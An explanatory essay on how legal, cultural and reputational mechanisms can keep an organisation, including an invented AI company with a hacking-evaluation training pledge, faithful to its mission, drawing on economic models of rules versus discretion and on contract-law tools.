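# Combining legal, cultural and reputational mechanisms to keep an organisation to its mission without freezing its mistakes

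## Why binding successors and letting them learn pull against each other

People who found an organisation for a purpose usually want it to keep that purpose after they have lost control of it. They can write the purpose into a charter, contract or trust, hire people who share it, or promise it publicly so that breaking the promise would damage the organisation's reputation. But their successors will know things the founders did not, and any method strong enough to hold successors to the purpose may also hold them to the founders' mistakes. Lawyers, economists and scholars of charities have long worked on this problem. It has become pressing again because companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are making promises about systems that nobody has built yet.

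### One pledge, two bad outcomes

The founders of Tarn, an invented AI company, worry that a model could become good enough at hacking to do serious harm, so they pledge to stop training any model that breaks into more than half of 100 simulated company networks without human help. They put the pledge in the company's charter, publish it, and recruit researchers who care about it.

Five years later, the founders are gone. A rival has released a stronger system, Tarn's largest investor is impatient, and Tarn's newest model breaks into 58 of the 100 networks. The test correctly shows that the model is dangerous. The new board drops the pledge anyway, arguing that stopping would only let a less careful company take the market.

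Suppose instead that the test was never much good. The simulated networks contain old weaknesses that real companies repaired years ago, and the test doesn't measure whether a model can trick an employee into giving up a password, which has turned out to be how the worst attacks begin. Tarn must stop training a model that scores 58 only because it has memorised old weaknesses, while training continues on a far more dangerous model that can trick employees but scores 40. Tarn's engineers know the test has these flaws, but the pledge still binds the company to it.

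The board that drops a sound pledge is an example of mission drift, an organisation's gradual or sudden departure from its stated purpose, usually under commercial or political pressure. The engineers who must obey a broken test face lock-in, where terms still bind after they have become wrong and are impossible or very hard to change. Lock-in can reduce safety as well as profit, since the broken test lets the worse model through. Both cases involve successors, meaning whoever will hold the power to decide later. That includes the founders themselves, because a founder with a payroll to meet and a rival ahead is no longer in the position they were in when they wrote the pledge.

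In both stories the successors want release from the pledge. If the founders make the pledge harder to change, they restrain the tempted board but make things worse for the engineers, and making it easier to change has the opposite effect on each.

Writing a better pledge at the start solves only part of the problem. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a legal study of agreements made before advanced AI arrives, O'Keefe separates three gaps in what the drafters know. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but not which one will occur, as with a coin toss. Under indeterminacy, they don't know what the possible outcomes are, as with rolling a die of unknown shape inside a bag. Under unfamiliarity, they may be able to name the outcome but have never experienced it. Tarn's founders could have dealt with uncertainty by writing a clause for every score from 0 to 100, but they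 could not have written a clause about deceived employees if none of them had thought of that possibility. O'Keefe also observes that larger coming changes make such agreements both more important and more difficult, because there is more to gain from shaping those changes and people know less about them.

O'Keefe's main conclusion is that the parties may have to set limits now and agree to accept some decisions that people will make within them later, with better knowledge. That would help with Tarn's broken test, but it would also give somebody at Tarn the power to declare a sound test broken.

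The pressure to do so is well documented outside AI, at least as theory. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call one form of it "amoral drift", which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains. A bidder offers a high price for a company's shares and plans to raise profits by dropping its social commitments. Each shareholder owns too little to decide the outcome, so even those who would like the company to stay as it is feel little responsibility and sell. Boards that foresee such a bid drop the commitments first. The chapter argues that AI companies face a different threat, from employees and suppliers who own equity and whose labour or computing power the company cannot do without. Its main example is the return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, days after the board had dismissed him, though the chapter concedes that its account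 of these events is partly speculation.

Smaller organisations drift too. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, a conceptual paper, traces drift to heavy dependence on one provider of resources and to competing institutional demands. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, cite earlier work on microfinance lenders that set out to serve poor people but drifted towards richer clients by making larger loans.

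### Learning or temptation

A change to the pledge counts as learning if new facts about the danger or the test would have persuaded Tarn's board even without rivals or investors to consider. If those facts haven't changed and the promise has only become harder to keep, the change counts as temptation. The distinction isn't always clear. If a careless rival is about to release the same capability, stopping may do nothing for safety. A successor could honestly call that a lesson about whether the pledge serves its purpose, but a tempted successor would make the same claim.

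From outside, the two boards look alike. Both would announce that the test no longer measures the danger, and the evidence for or against that claim would be in test logs and the judgement of engineers. O'Keefe uses the legal scholar Richard Craswell's distinction between unobservable information, which the other side cannot see, and nonverifiable information, which the parties can see but cannot prove to a court. The real intentions of Tarn's directors are unobservable. Even if everyone in the building can see that the test is worthless, that fact may be nonverifiable, because a judge would hear one expert for the company and another against it.

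A board whose rival is ahead also has a self-interested reason to look for faults in the test, and most tests have some. These faults may be real, but the board could have found them two years earlier, and it probably did not look as hard for faults that made the test too lenient.

Unlike the definition above, the one used by Grimes and colleagues treats mission drift as a discontinuity that audiences perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. On their account, the same departure can strike people as inauthentic or as responsive. In their example, Walt Disney drew criticism in the early 1980s for *Trenchcoat*, a film with adult themes, although it did well at the box office. When the company released a PG-13 film under its family label in 2003, industry experts thought it was recognising that the market had changed. This definition excludes departures that no outsider notices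 and includes honest corrections that look bad. That is reasonable for a study of reputation, since customers and journalists can react only to what they see. But founders who rely on a public promise therefore run the risk that outsiders will penalise a successor who openly corrects an error and overlook one who quietly abandons the purpose.

Timing gives outsiders some evidence of why a test was changed. If Tarn replaces a weak test with a stricter one while its best model still scores 20, temptation is an unlikely explanation. If it drops the test the week a model scores 58, an outsider has good reason to suspect temptation, but no proof.

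### How the mechanisms differ

Tarn's founders used legal, cultural and reputational mechanisms. A legal mechanism is a term that a court, regulator or other holder of legal rights can enforce, such as a charter clause, contract, trust or statute. A cultural mechanism is a set of shared expectations that an organisation's members maintain through hiring, promotion, dissent and resignation. A reputational mechanism is a public promise whose maker loses trust, staff, customers or political goodwill by breaking it. When an organisation combines these mechanisms, each is a layer with its own enforcer and procedure for change.

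| | Legal | Cultural | Reputational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Courts, regulators, and people with a right to sue or to vote | Colleagues and managers, by hiring, promoting, objecting and leaving | Customers, staff, journalists, politicians |
| Who can change it | Whoever the amendment procedure names | Nobody by a vote; leaders and newcomers shift it by what they do | The promisor can rewrite the words; the audience decides what that costs |
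| How fast | From one board meeting to many years | Usually years; much faster after rapid hiring or a wave of departures | The words in a day; lost trust returns slowly |
| How a breach comes to light | Somebody with legal rights learns of it and objects | Insiders notice first, outsiders late or never | Outsiders compare the promise with visible conduct |
| Usual failure | Nobody entitled to object wants to, or the wording no longer fits the facts | Newcomers never take it up, or pay pulls against it | The audience does not notice, does not care, or has nowhere better to go |

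The columns describe typical cases, but the cases within each vary widely, and legal terms are the clearest example. Many American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter allows stockholders to change a company's bylaws, its internal rules. The charter may also give the directors that power, and the board can then rewrite a bylaw at a single meeting.

The charter itself is harder to change. Open Casebook, an online legal textbook, describes it as "not a 'forever' contract", but one that neither side can alter alone, because the board must propose an amendment and holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must approve it. The statement of purpose can be amended like the rest of the charter, under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*. Founders can require a supermajority, say two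 thirds or 80%, and later holders can remove that requirement only by the same supermajority. In a corporation without stock, the usual form for a nonprofit, a majority of the governing body can amend the charter with no other vote, unless the charter provides otherwise. A founder who picks the nonprofit form because it sounds the most binding may therefore end up with a purpose clause that takes fewer people to change, although charity law adds its own limits.

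Culture also varies in how long it lasts. If a young company doubles its staff every year, most of its people soon have no memory of why the founders wrote the pledge. In an old profession, habits may outlast several rewrites of the employment contract, and a manager who wants to change them may find that no document gives the power to do so. *Governance in integrated hybrid organizations* (Wolf and Mair, 2019) proposes proactive governance from the inside as a way for social enterprises to keep their purpose, but as a complement to external control, which it still considers necessary. Reputational promises differ mainly in how exact they are. Tarn can reinterpret a promise "to put safety first" without anyone being able to show a breach, but it can't do the same with a promise that specifies 50 networks out of 100.

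### Public benefit corporations, nonprofit control and purpose trusts

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the company to report to its shareholders on that benefit at least every two years. The directors owe no duty to the outsiders who stand to benefit, and a balancing decision satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and one that a person of sound judgement could approve.

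Under nonprofit control, an organisation without shareholders oversees a business. The nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its purpose, while the business can sell equity to investors. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted this arrangement when it needed more capital for research.

Trustees of a purpose trust manage property for a stated aim rather than for particular people, as in an ordinary trust. In place of a beneficiary, Delaware's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, provides for an "enforcer", appointed by the trust's terms or a court, who must consent to certain modifications unless those terms provide otherwise. Oregon State Bar's *Stewardship Trusts* (2019) explains that when such a trust owns a business, the people who make the decisions do not gain directly from higher profits. Such a trust can also hold only the right to choose directors. Anthropic (2026) announced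 in November the closing of its initial public offering, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that a trust elects four of the company's seven directors.

All of these forms depend on someone who is both entitled and willing to object. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so listing lets far more shareholders sue. But a shareholder whose shares rose because the company dropped a safety promise has little reason to complain. For a nonprofit, typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. A purpose trust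 can give its enforcer the sole right to sue, and then much depends on who picks the enforcer.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Statutes, charters and trust deeds establish who may act, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone will. Much of the argument over mission guardians (directors or trustees whom investors do not choose and who may put the mission above profit) is about whether they will use their powers.

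Formal models can give exact answers, such as how strong temptation must be before a fixed rule does better than trusting a successor's discretion. But those answers hold only under the models' assumptions, and at a company like Tarn nobody can measure how tempted the next board will be or how much it will have learned. In experiments, researchers assign people at random to a rigid or a flexible agreement, so they can attribute a difference in average behaviour to the agreement. However, the stakes are usually small and the sessions short, while an organisation may take ten years to drift from its mission.

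Studies of many treaties, constitutions or companies cover decades, but they are prone to selection bias. A founder who gives a company to a foundation probably differs from one who sells it, and that difference, rather than the foundation's ownership, may explain why the company kept to its mission.

Case studies give the closest view of the decision. IESE, a business school, describes research that followed two unnamed social enterprises over five years. One corrected its drift after opening a dialogue with charities, public bodies and volunteer groups that shared its social commitment. The other admitted defeat, and its president said that it could probably become an ordinary for-profit "without changing anything". Such evidence can show the order of events and what the people involved believed they were doing, but two enterprises are too few to show that the dialogue caused the correction.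 The AI companies are also few, their histories are short, and the best-documented episodes are those where something went visibly wrong.

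## What formal models say about rules and discretion

Economists have worked on the choice between binding successors and trusting them mostly with central banks, governments and household savings in mind.

### Why a well-meaning successor breaks a good promise

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that successors can break a good promise even if they share the founders' aims completely. The article is one of the two for which they won the economics prize, according to a background paper (Nobel Prize, 2004).

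One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody lived there, so it announces that it won't build dams. But if people build houses there anyway, the government's best choice is then to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have put less effort into inventing.

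Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. It is the best option when someone makes it but not when someone has to carry it out, even though nobody's aims have changed and nobody has learned anything new.

Kydland and Prescott's main model concerns inflation. It assumes that unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u is unemployment, u* its natural rate, x actual inflation, xᵉ expected inflation and λ a positive constant. Once people have fixed their expectations, a government that dislikes unemployment gains from a little extra inflation. People know this and expect the extra inflation from the start, so xᵉ equals x, and the country gets the inflation while unemployment stays at u*. A government that could not choose extra inflation would have had the same unemployment with stable prices. Kydland and Prescott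 write that policymakers should lack discretion, but that the reason is "not that they are stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even in a society of identical households, where no conflict of interest could explain it.

Researchers may accept lower pay at Tarn, and legislators may leave the company alone, because they believe its pledge. By the time a model scores 58, Tarn has already hired the researchers and the legislators have turned to other issues. A director with exactly the founders' values, who considers only the future effects of her decision, could then vote to drop the pledge, even though the researchers would not have joined if they had foreseen her vote.

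In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, a more recent model of a central bank, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues find a large welfare loss from lack of commitment compared with inflation targeting. There is no particular reason to expect a loss of the same size at a company. More importantly, Kydland and Prescott set uncertainty aside, arguing that a policy can list what to do in each observable circumstance. That leaves out the problem of Tarn's broken test, where nobody had listed the circumstance that mattered. Their argument explains why being able to keep a promise is valuable, but it gives founders little help in deciding what to promise.

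Their practical proposal leaves room for learning. They want simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and they suggest that Congress could change the rules through laws that take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. The delay removes most of the gain from surprising people who relied on the old rule. Tarn's board could still replace a bad test this way, though two years is a long time to keep following a bad test.

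### Removing only the choices that nothing could justify

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, include the value of new information in their model. A person decides today which choices to leave open for tomorrow. Tomorrow the person will learn how badly they need money right away (θ), and will also feel tempted to spend too much. Today's self values spending c and saving k at θU(c) + W(k), where U and W measure the satisfaction from each. Tomorrow's self values them at θU(c) + βW(k), with β no greater than 1. If β is 0.8, tomorrow's self gives savings only 80% of the weight that today's self does. Nobody else can observe θ, and today's self can remove options but can't attach payments to them.

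Without temptation, the best plan leaves every option open. With temptation and no news to come, it leaves only one. When both are present, the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving, which binds on everyone whose need is above some threshold θₚ. Where the threshold lies inside the range of possible needs, it satisfies

θₚ/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θₚ]

A tempted person with need θₚ spends as much as an untempted person with the larger need θₚ/β. The planner sets the minimum where θₚ/β, the exaggerated need of the first person it affects, equals the average true need of everyone it holds back. Stronger temptation leads to a higher minimum.

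Some people want to spend more than an untempted person would, even one in the greatest possible need. No fact about their circumstances could justify the request, so refusing it loses no information. By the same reasoning, Tarn's charter should forbid conduct that no discovery could justify. The model implies that the charter should go somewhat further and also forbid some conduct that a discovery might justify, because close to that boundary commitment is still worth more than flexibility.

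Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do, where the minimum becomes a spending cap. A cap alone is best only if the probability of each level of need doesn't fall too steeply as need rises. Many common distributions meet that condition, and almost all do when temptation is mild. When the condition isn't met, the planner can do better by also removing some intermediate options, or sometimes by offering an option that wastes part of the money.

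The result also requires an upper limit on need. In one family of distributions without a limit, the best plan is complete freedom if extreme needs are common enough, and a single fixed choice for everybody if they are rarer. This is a serious problem for anyone writing terms about advanced AI, because founders who cannot list the possible outcomes, which O'Keefe calls indeterminacy, are unlikely to know how common the extreme ones are.

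### Rules that successors can break at a price

Promises can also hold most of the time. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model "quasi commitment", in which a central bank makes the best plan it can but gives in to the temptation to abandon it with a fixed probability. This covers everything between a binding promise and none, but the breaches come at random, whether or not there is a good reason for them. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, tie the exceptions to circumstances. They favour combining a simple, verifiable rule with discretion, so that policymakers can react to a rare shock before they have worked out a formula for it. Somebody must then decide which shocks count as rare, and a policymaker who is tempted to break the rule will count too many.

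Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, deals with this by charging for the exception. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, restates the result. Politicians who know that they will be tempted to inflate hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than they do. They keep the power to override or dismiss the banker, at a political cost k. They use that power only if

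(politicians' loss under the banker's policy) − (their loss under their own choice) > k

The banker can foresee this. In ordinary times the gap is smaller than k and the banker ignores the politicians. In extreme circumstances the banker gives way just far enough that overriding is not worth k to the politicians. The politicians therefore never override the banker, but policy still moves toward what they want when the pressure is great enough.

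Suppose, for illustration, that the politicians' loss is the squared distance between actual policy and their preferred policy, and that k is 0.09. They will then tolerate a distance of up to 0.3. If they want a policy 0.2 above the banker's, the banker doesn't change it, but if they want one 0.5 above, the banker raises it by 0.2 to reduce the distance to 0.3.

The banker responds to how much the politicians want a change, regardless of why they want it. That works if temptation is roughly constant, because an unusually large demand then means something unusual has happened in the economy. At Tarn, temptation varies at least as much as the facts do, and a rival's release could push the board's demand past k even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger. An escape clause can also make its own use more likely. If workers expect the government to give up on low inflation, they ask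 for higher wages, which makes giving up more attractive.

Lohmann's model also depends on the banker being able to recognise an emergency, though no court has to verify it. In Amador and colleagues' model, only the tempted party knows the facts, and under their condition on the distribution of shocks, adding a wasteful penalty for exceeding a cap does not improve on the cap alone. A mission guardian who relied on the board for all technical information would be in a much weaker position than Lohmann's banker.

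Choosing k is also difficult. If it is zero, the politicians decide everything, and if it is very large, the banker never has to give way to them. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observe that policymakers hold back from strong commitments because the penalty for abandoning them is larger. If founders demand a very large penalty for abandoning a commitment, their company may not sign one at all.

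In Lohmann's later account, k comes from audiences who punish a breach. Voters can punish most severely, but they follow few details and cannot easily tell a justified exception from a broken promise. Specialists can tell the difference but have less power to punish. Germany's central bank regularly missed its announced money supply target and explained each miss to the experts who followed it, and its reputation did not suffer. If Tarn replaces its test, security researchers might accept the explanation while the public hears only that an AI company has dropped a safety pledge. Either audience can deter Tarn only while Tarn still needs its goodwill.

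### Capping a biased successor

A small numerical example from the literature on optimal delegation illustrates the trade-off. Amador and colleagues trace this literature to Bengt Holmström's work, from 1977 onwards, on managers who are better informed than their principals but want something different. Early papers assumed squared losses and let the manager choose freely within one interval. Melumad and Shibano (1991) were among those who dropped the restriction to one interval.

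Tarn's founders want to decide now how much risk their successor may accept when releasing a model. On their scale, 0 is the lowest level that could be right and 1 is the highest. The right level θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the successor will see it. The successor has a bias b and so wants θ + b. The founders' loss is the square of the difference between the level chosen and the right one.

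The best fixed rule is 0.5, the average right level. Its expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. With full discretion the successor always misses by b, so the loss is b², which is 0.04 if b is 0.2 and 0.16 if b is 0.4. Discretion is better than the fixed rule when b is below about 0.29.

Now let the founders set a cap c and leave the successor free below it. The successor chooses θ + b where that is allowed, and c otherwise. The expected loss is

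b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3

The first term covers cases where θ is below c − b, so the cap has no effect and the successor overshoots by b. The second covers cases where θ lies between c − b and c, so the cap restrains the successor but still allows too much risk. The third covers cases where θ is above c, so the cap forces the successor to be too cautious.

Raising the cap slightly increases the loss at a rate of b², because the successor can overshoot fully in more cases. It also reduces the loss at a rate of (1 − c)², because the cap causes less excessive caution at the top. The best cap makes the two equal, so

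c = 1 − b

and putting this back into the formula gives a loss of

b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³

If b is 0.2, the best cap is 0.8 and the loss is 0.029. If b is 0.4, the best cap is 0.6 and the loss is 0.075. If b is 0.5, the best cap is 0.5, which binds in every case and is therefore the same as the fixed rule. As in Amador and colleagues' condition, the best cap equals the average right level in the cases where it binds. For example, a cap of 0.8 binds a successor with b = 0.2 whenever θ is above 0.6, and the average θ in those cases is 0.8.

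Also forbidding a band of levels in the middle would raise the average squared error here, because successors who wanted a level inside the band would move to its nearer edge, half of them up and half down.

| Arrangement | Loss if b = 0.2 | Loss if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule at 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Full discretion | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Cap at 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| Cap at 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.075 |

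Founders who misjudge their successors' bias can lose the whole benefit of the cap. If they expect a bias of 0.4 and set the cap at 0.6, but the actual bias is 0.2, their loss is 0.040, the same as with no cap. If they expect 0.2 and set the cap at 0.8, but the actual bias is 0.4, their loss is 0.088, which is worse than under the fixed rule.

No cap in this example brings the loss to zero while the successor has any bias and nobody can verify θ. A tighter cap prevents some overreach but causes some excessive caution. Lowering b itself, such as by hiring people who share the purpose or giving them a reputation to protect, reduces overreach without adding to that caution. Reducing b from 0.4 to 0.2 with no cap lowers the loss to 0.040, compared with 0.075 under the best cap for the more biased successor. If the founders have already fixed the cap at 0.6, the same reduction in b also gives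 a loss of 0.040, which raising the cap to 0.8 would lower further. Improvements in culture are therefore worth more when the legal cap can be adjusted in response. A loose cap that suited a loyal board also becomes a poor one if the board becomes less loyal.

These figures have no unit, and squared error treats excessive risk and excessive caution as equally bad. If the founders consider excessive risk four times as bad as an equal amount of excessive caution, the best cap for b = 0.2 falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

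### Verifiable facts, unknown bias and biased founders

If a court could verify θ, the founders could require the successor to choose it, and the loss would be zero whatever the bias. Amador and colleagues make the same point about their model. Partial verification also helps a good deal. Suppose an auditor can prove only whether the right level is above or below 0.5, and the founders write separate terms for each half. For b = 0.2, the lowest achievable loss falls from 0.029 to 0.019. For b = 0.4, it falls from 0.075 to 0.021, which the founders can achieve by fixing the level at 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper half. The auditor helps the founders more when the successor is more biased, which is a reason to use contract tools that turn a disputed judgement into a provable fact.

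The founders don't need an auditor if the only levels that could ever be right are 0 and 1, because they can permit only those two. Even a successor with a bias of 0.4 will then choose correctly, since the right option is always the one closer to what the successor wants. Amador and colleagues prove a similar result for two levels of need and mild temptation, and note that it fails once need can take any value in a range. Clear categories in a safety pledge could work the same way if intermediate cases are rare.

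Usually the founders won't know the successor's bias, b. If they think 0.2 and 0.4 equally likely, the best single cap is about 0.68. It loses 0.033 with the less biased successor and 0.077 with the more biased one, in each case only slightly more than the cap designed for that successor. Not knowing the bias therefore adds fairly little to the loss here. The founders lose more if they are confident about the bias and wrong.

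The founders may also be the biased party. Suppose the successor wants exactly the right level, while the founders are too cautious and always prefer a level 0.2 lower. To the founders, the successor always asks for 0.2 too much, so the reasoning above leads them to a cap of 0.6. By their own measure, the cap reduces the loss from 0.040 to 0.029. Measured against the right level, it raises the loss from zero to 0.021, entirely in cases where accepting more risk was correct. The founders can't discover the mistake by watching the successor, who asks for 0.2 more than they would like whichever side is biased. They would need evidence about θ from someone who shares neither side's bias.

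## Legal tools that leave some decisions for later

Contract lawyers have several ways to bind people now while leaving part of a decision to someone who will know more later. O'Keefe collected five of them in 2019 for the Centre for the Governance of AI. All five support his proposal for "constrained temporal decision transmission", in which the parties set limits now and agree to accept some later decisions within them. The limits are partly a legal necessity, because courts enforce an agreement only if they can work out what each party owes.

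Parties also leave gaps that they could have filled. Negotiation takes time and money, and a proud seller may take offence at a clause about his own bad faith. The parties may also distrust the courts. In an example from Craswell, it would be efficient to excuse a seller whose costs rise by more than 127%, but the parties doubt that a judge could measure those costs accurately. Tarn's founders might similarly omit the words "unless the test no longer measures the danger" because they doubt that a judge could accurately decide whether it still does.

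O'Keefe offers the tools as pointers for non-lawyers and doesn't study how well they worked in earlier upheavals. Most of his examples come from sales, leases and construction, where each party wants something from the other and will complain if it doesn't get it. A company's pledge about its own mission often has no such second party.

### Options and excuses

An option keeps an offer open while the person who holds it gathers information. In O'Keefe's example, A offers to sell B a property for $5,000 within thirty days, and B pays $100 for A's promise not to withdraw the offer. Tarn could give a safety charity a ten-year option to place an inspector in the company, which the charity could use once a model breaks into more than half of the test networks. The charity, which isn't responsible for Tarn's finances, would then make the choice. But it could only accept or refuse the terms as written.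 If the terms gave the inspector access to the network tests but not to tests of deception, the option would be of little use against the attacks that matter. O'Keefe therefore suggests combining options with other tools, for example by creating an option to reopen negotiations.

The impossibility doctrines apply even if the contract has no clause covering the event. An American court can release a party from a contract when an event makes performance impracticable, as long as the party did not cause the event and the contract rested on the assumption that it wouldn't happen. A court can also release a party when such an event destroys the contract's main purpose. For example, a hotel owner who pays a country club to admit his guests can stop paying if a fire puts him out of business.

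Courts do not easily excuse a party from a contract because circumstances have changed. In another of O'Keefe's examples, a shipowner agrees during the Suez crisis to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a flat rate. Fighting closes the canal days after the ship sails, and the voyage grows from 10,000 miles to 13,000. The shipowner must still complete the voyage or pay damages. Treaty law has a similar doctrine, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things thus standing"), but O'Keefe cites a scholar who found no court case in which a state had used it successfully.

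If Tarn had made its pledge in a contract, these doctrines would give the tempted board little help, because a change in market conditions is usually no excuse. The engineers with the broken test might also fail. Tarn can still stop training, so they would have to show that the test's failure had destroyed the main purpose of the agreement. Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield, whose economic analysis O'Keefe uses, argue that the loss should fall on whichever party could more easily have prevented it or insured against it. For an outdated test, that is probably the company that ran it. Even if a court released Tarn, it would end the old duty without substituting a better test.

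### Standards, and when a fixed rule is cheaper

A rule fixes the required act in advance, while a standard fixes a test that somebody will apply later. "Stop if the model breaks into more than 50 networks" is a rule, and "use appropriate safeguards" is a standard. Commercial contracts use many standards. A *force majeure* clause suspends a party's duty while an outside event it could not avoid prevents performance, without listing every such event. A "best efforts" clause requires a distributor to promote a product without specifying how many advertisements to buy.

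American courts enforce some of these clauses and reject others. In *Proteus Books v. Cherry Lane Music* (1989), a contract required books to be marketed with "due professional skill and competence". The court upheld the clause because book-trade practices gave those words a meaning. In *Pinnacle Books v. Harlequin Enterprises* (1981), an author and a publisher had promised their "best efforts" to agree on renewing their contract. The court refused to enforce the promise because it found no objective criteria for measuring either side's efforts. A duty to use "appropriate safeguards" would be easier to enforce if AI developers had settled practices that a judge could consult. Where practices are new or disputed, founders would do better to name an outside document or body that sets the standard.

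The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, because somebody must work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people must predict how an adjudicator will apply them, and the adjudicator must then work out their content for each case.

Suppose that writing a good rule costs Tarn $1 million and each use of it costs $10,000, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $100,000 to use. After n uses, the totals are

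rule: 1,000,000 + 10,000n
standard: 100,000 + 100,000n

The rule and the standard cost the same at ten uses. If Tarn trains three models a year and the rule stays accurate for two years, Tarn uses it only six times before it must write another, so the standard is cheaper. If the rule stays accurate for twenty models, it costs $1.2 million, compared with $2.1 million for the standard.

Those totals don't account for how people behave. As Kaplow points out, people are more likely to comply with a rule if they can easily find out what it requires. Tarn's engineers can check a score before they start an expensive training run, but under a standard they may learn only afterwards that the run was unacceptable. A standard also gives Tarn more opportunity to mislead. If only Tarn knows what a safeguard would cost, it can exaggerate the cost and argue that the safeguard isn't "appropriate".

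A later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), separates how detailed a legal command is from when somebody supplies that detail. Repairing Tarn's pledge by adding tests of deception would make it a more detailed rule, and the founders could have done that without giving anyone discretion, if they had thought of it. A standard is more useful against dangers they could not have thought of.

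A rule also does more damage when it is hard to change. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), legal researchers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock point to a vetoed 2024 California bill that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, had the bill become law, changing the threshold would have required a new statute. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator set and update such thresholds, though they accept that this makes the decisions less directly accountable to voters.

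### Renegotiation and outside decision-makers

A contract can also require the parties to renegotiate if circumstances change. O’Keefe quotes a 1994 model agreement for exploration in Qatar that requires this if a later law affects the contractor's finances. Both sides must then negotiate in good faith towards a solution that "maintains the economic equilibrium" of the agreement. The legal scholar Klaus Peter Berger finds that such a clause usually also requires the parties to share relevant information, give reasons for their proposals and, except in an emergency, avoid taking steps that pre-empt the outcome of the talks. Under a clause like this, Tarn couldn't train the disputed model while discussing whether the pledge should allow it.

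The talks may still fail. The tribunal in *Kuwait v. Aminoil* (1982), an oil dispute, held that "an obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree". Bargaining power may also have changed since the parties signed. Foreign companies' weakened position allowed many newly independent countries to renegotiate concessions the companies had obtained under colonial rule. O'Keefe suggests setting a default that offsets such a change, such as a large payment from the stronger party if the talks fail. Tarn's founders could choose a default that leaves training suspended, so that the board gains nothing by stalling.

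The parties can instead give the decision to a third party. In expert determination, a specialist settles a technical or valuation dispute, and courts overturn the result only on narrow grounds such as fraud or partiality. Arbitration is more formal, and courts at home and in many other countries enforce arbitrators' awards directly. Large construction projects often use dispute boards, typically three neutral experts who start work when the project does, so they know the site before anything goes wrong. Depending on the contract, their decisions are advisory, binding for the time being or final.

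A standing board would suit Tarn's broken test, because its members could read the logs as they accumulated instead of relying on rival experts years later. Even the auditor with partial knowledge in the delegation example reduced the loss considerably. But a board may make mistakes or split the difference between the parties. A contract that names an expert becomes useless if that person dies or develops a conflict of interest, so O'Keefe recommends naming a body that will choose one. If the losing side ignores an expert's decision, the winner usually needs a court or an arbitrator to enforce it.

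### Terms for changing a company's own rules

A company that writes a pledge into its charter is mostly making rules for its own successors, so the amendment procedure has to provide much of the constraint that a second party would provide in a contract. If Tarn's charter requires an 80% vote for any change to the pledge, holders of slightly more than 20% of the shares can block the repair of a broken test as easily as the removal of a sound one.

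Founders could require an 80% vote to loosen the pledge but only a simple majority to tighten it. That works for a change from 50 networks to 60. But if Tarn replaces the network test with a test of deception, the new test may allow the model that scored 58 and forbid the one that scored 40. The charter should specify who decides whether such a change counts as loosening.

A delay, like the two years that Kydland and Prescott suggested for economic rules, deals with temptation more directly. If changes to Tarn's pledge took effect only after a year, staff, investors and journalists would also have that long to object. The founders could let changes that make the pledge stricter take effect immediately. A board that expects trouble could evade the delay by starting the amendment process every year, so that a weaker pledge was always about to take effect. The charter could prevent this by requiring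 a second vote at the end of the delay. A delay also doesn't help much against pressure that lasts longer than a year, as competition between AI companies probably will.

Sunset and review clauses differ in what happens if nobody acts. Under a sunset clause, a term expires unless it is renewed. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Under a review clause, people must reconsider the term on a fixed date, but it remains in force unless they change it. The difference matters a lot for a safety pledge, because a board tempted to drop the pledge could do so under a sunset clause by doing nothing, but under a review clause it would have to propose a change and defend it. Founders who want old numbers to expire could have the figure of 50 networks lapse after three years, with a stricter figure applying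 until the company adopts a new one. This would give the board a reason to update the test.

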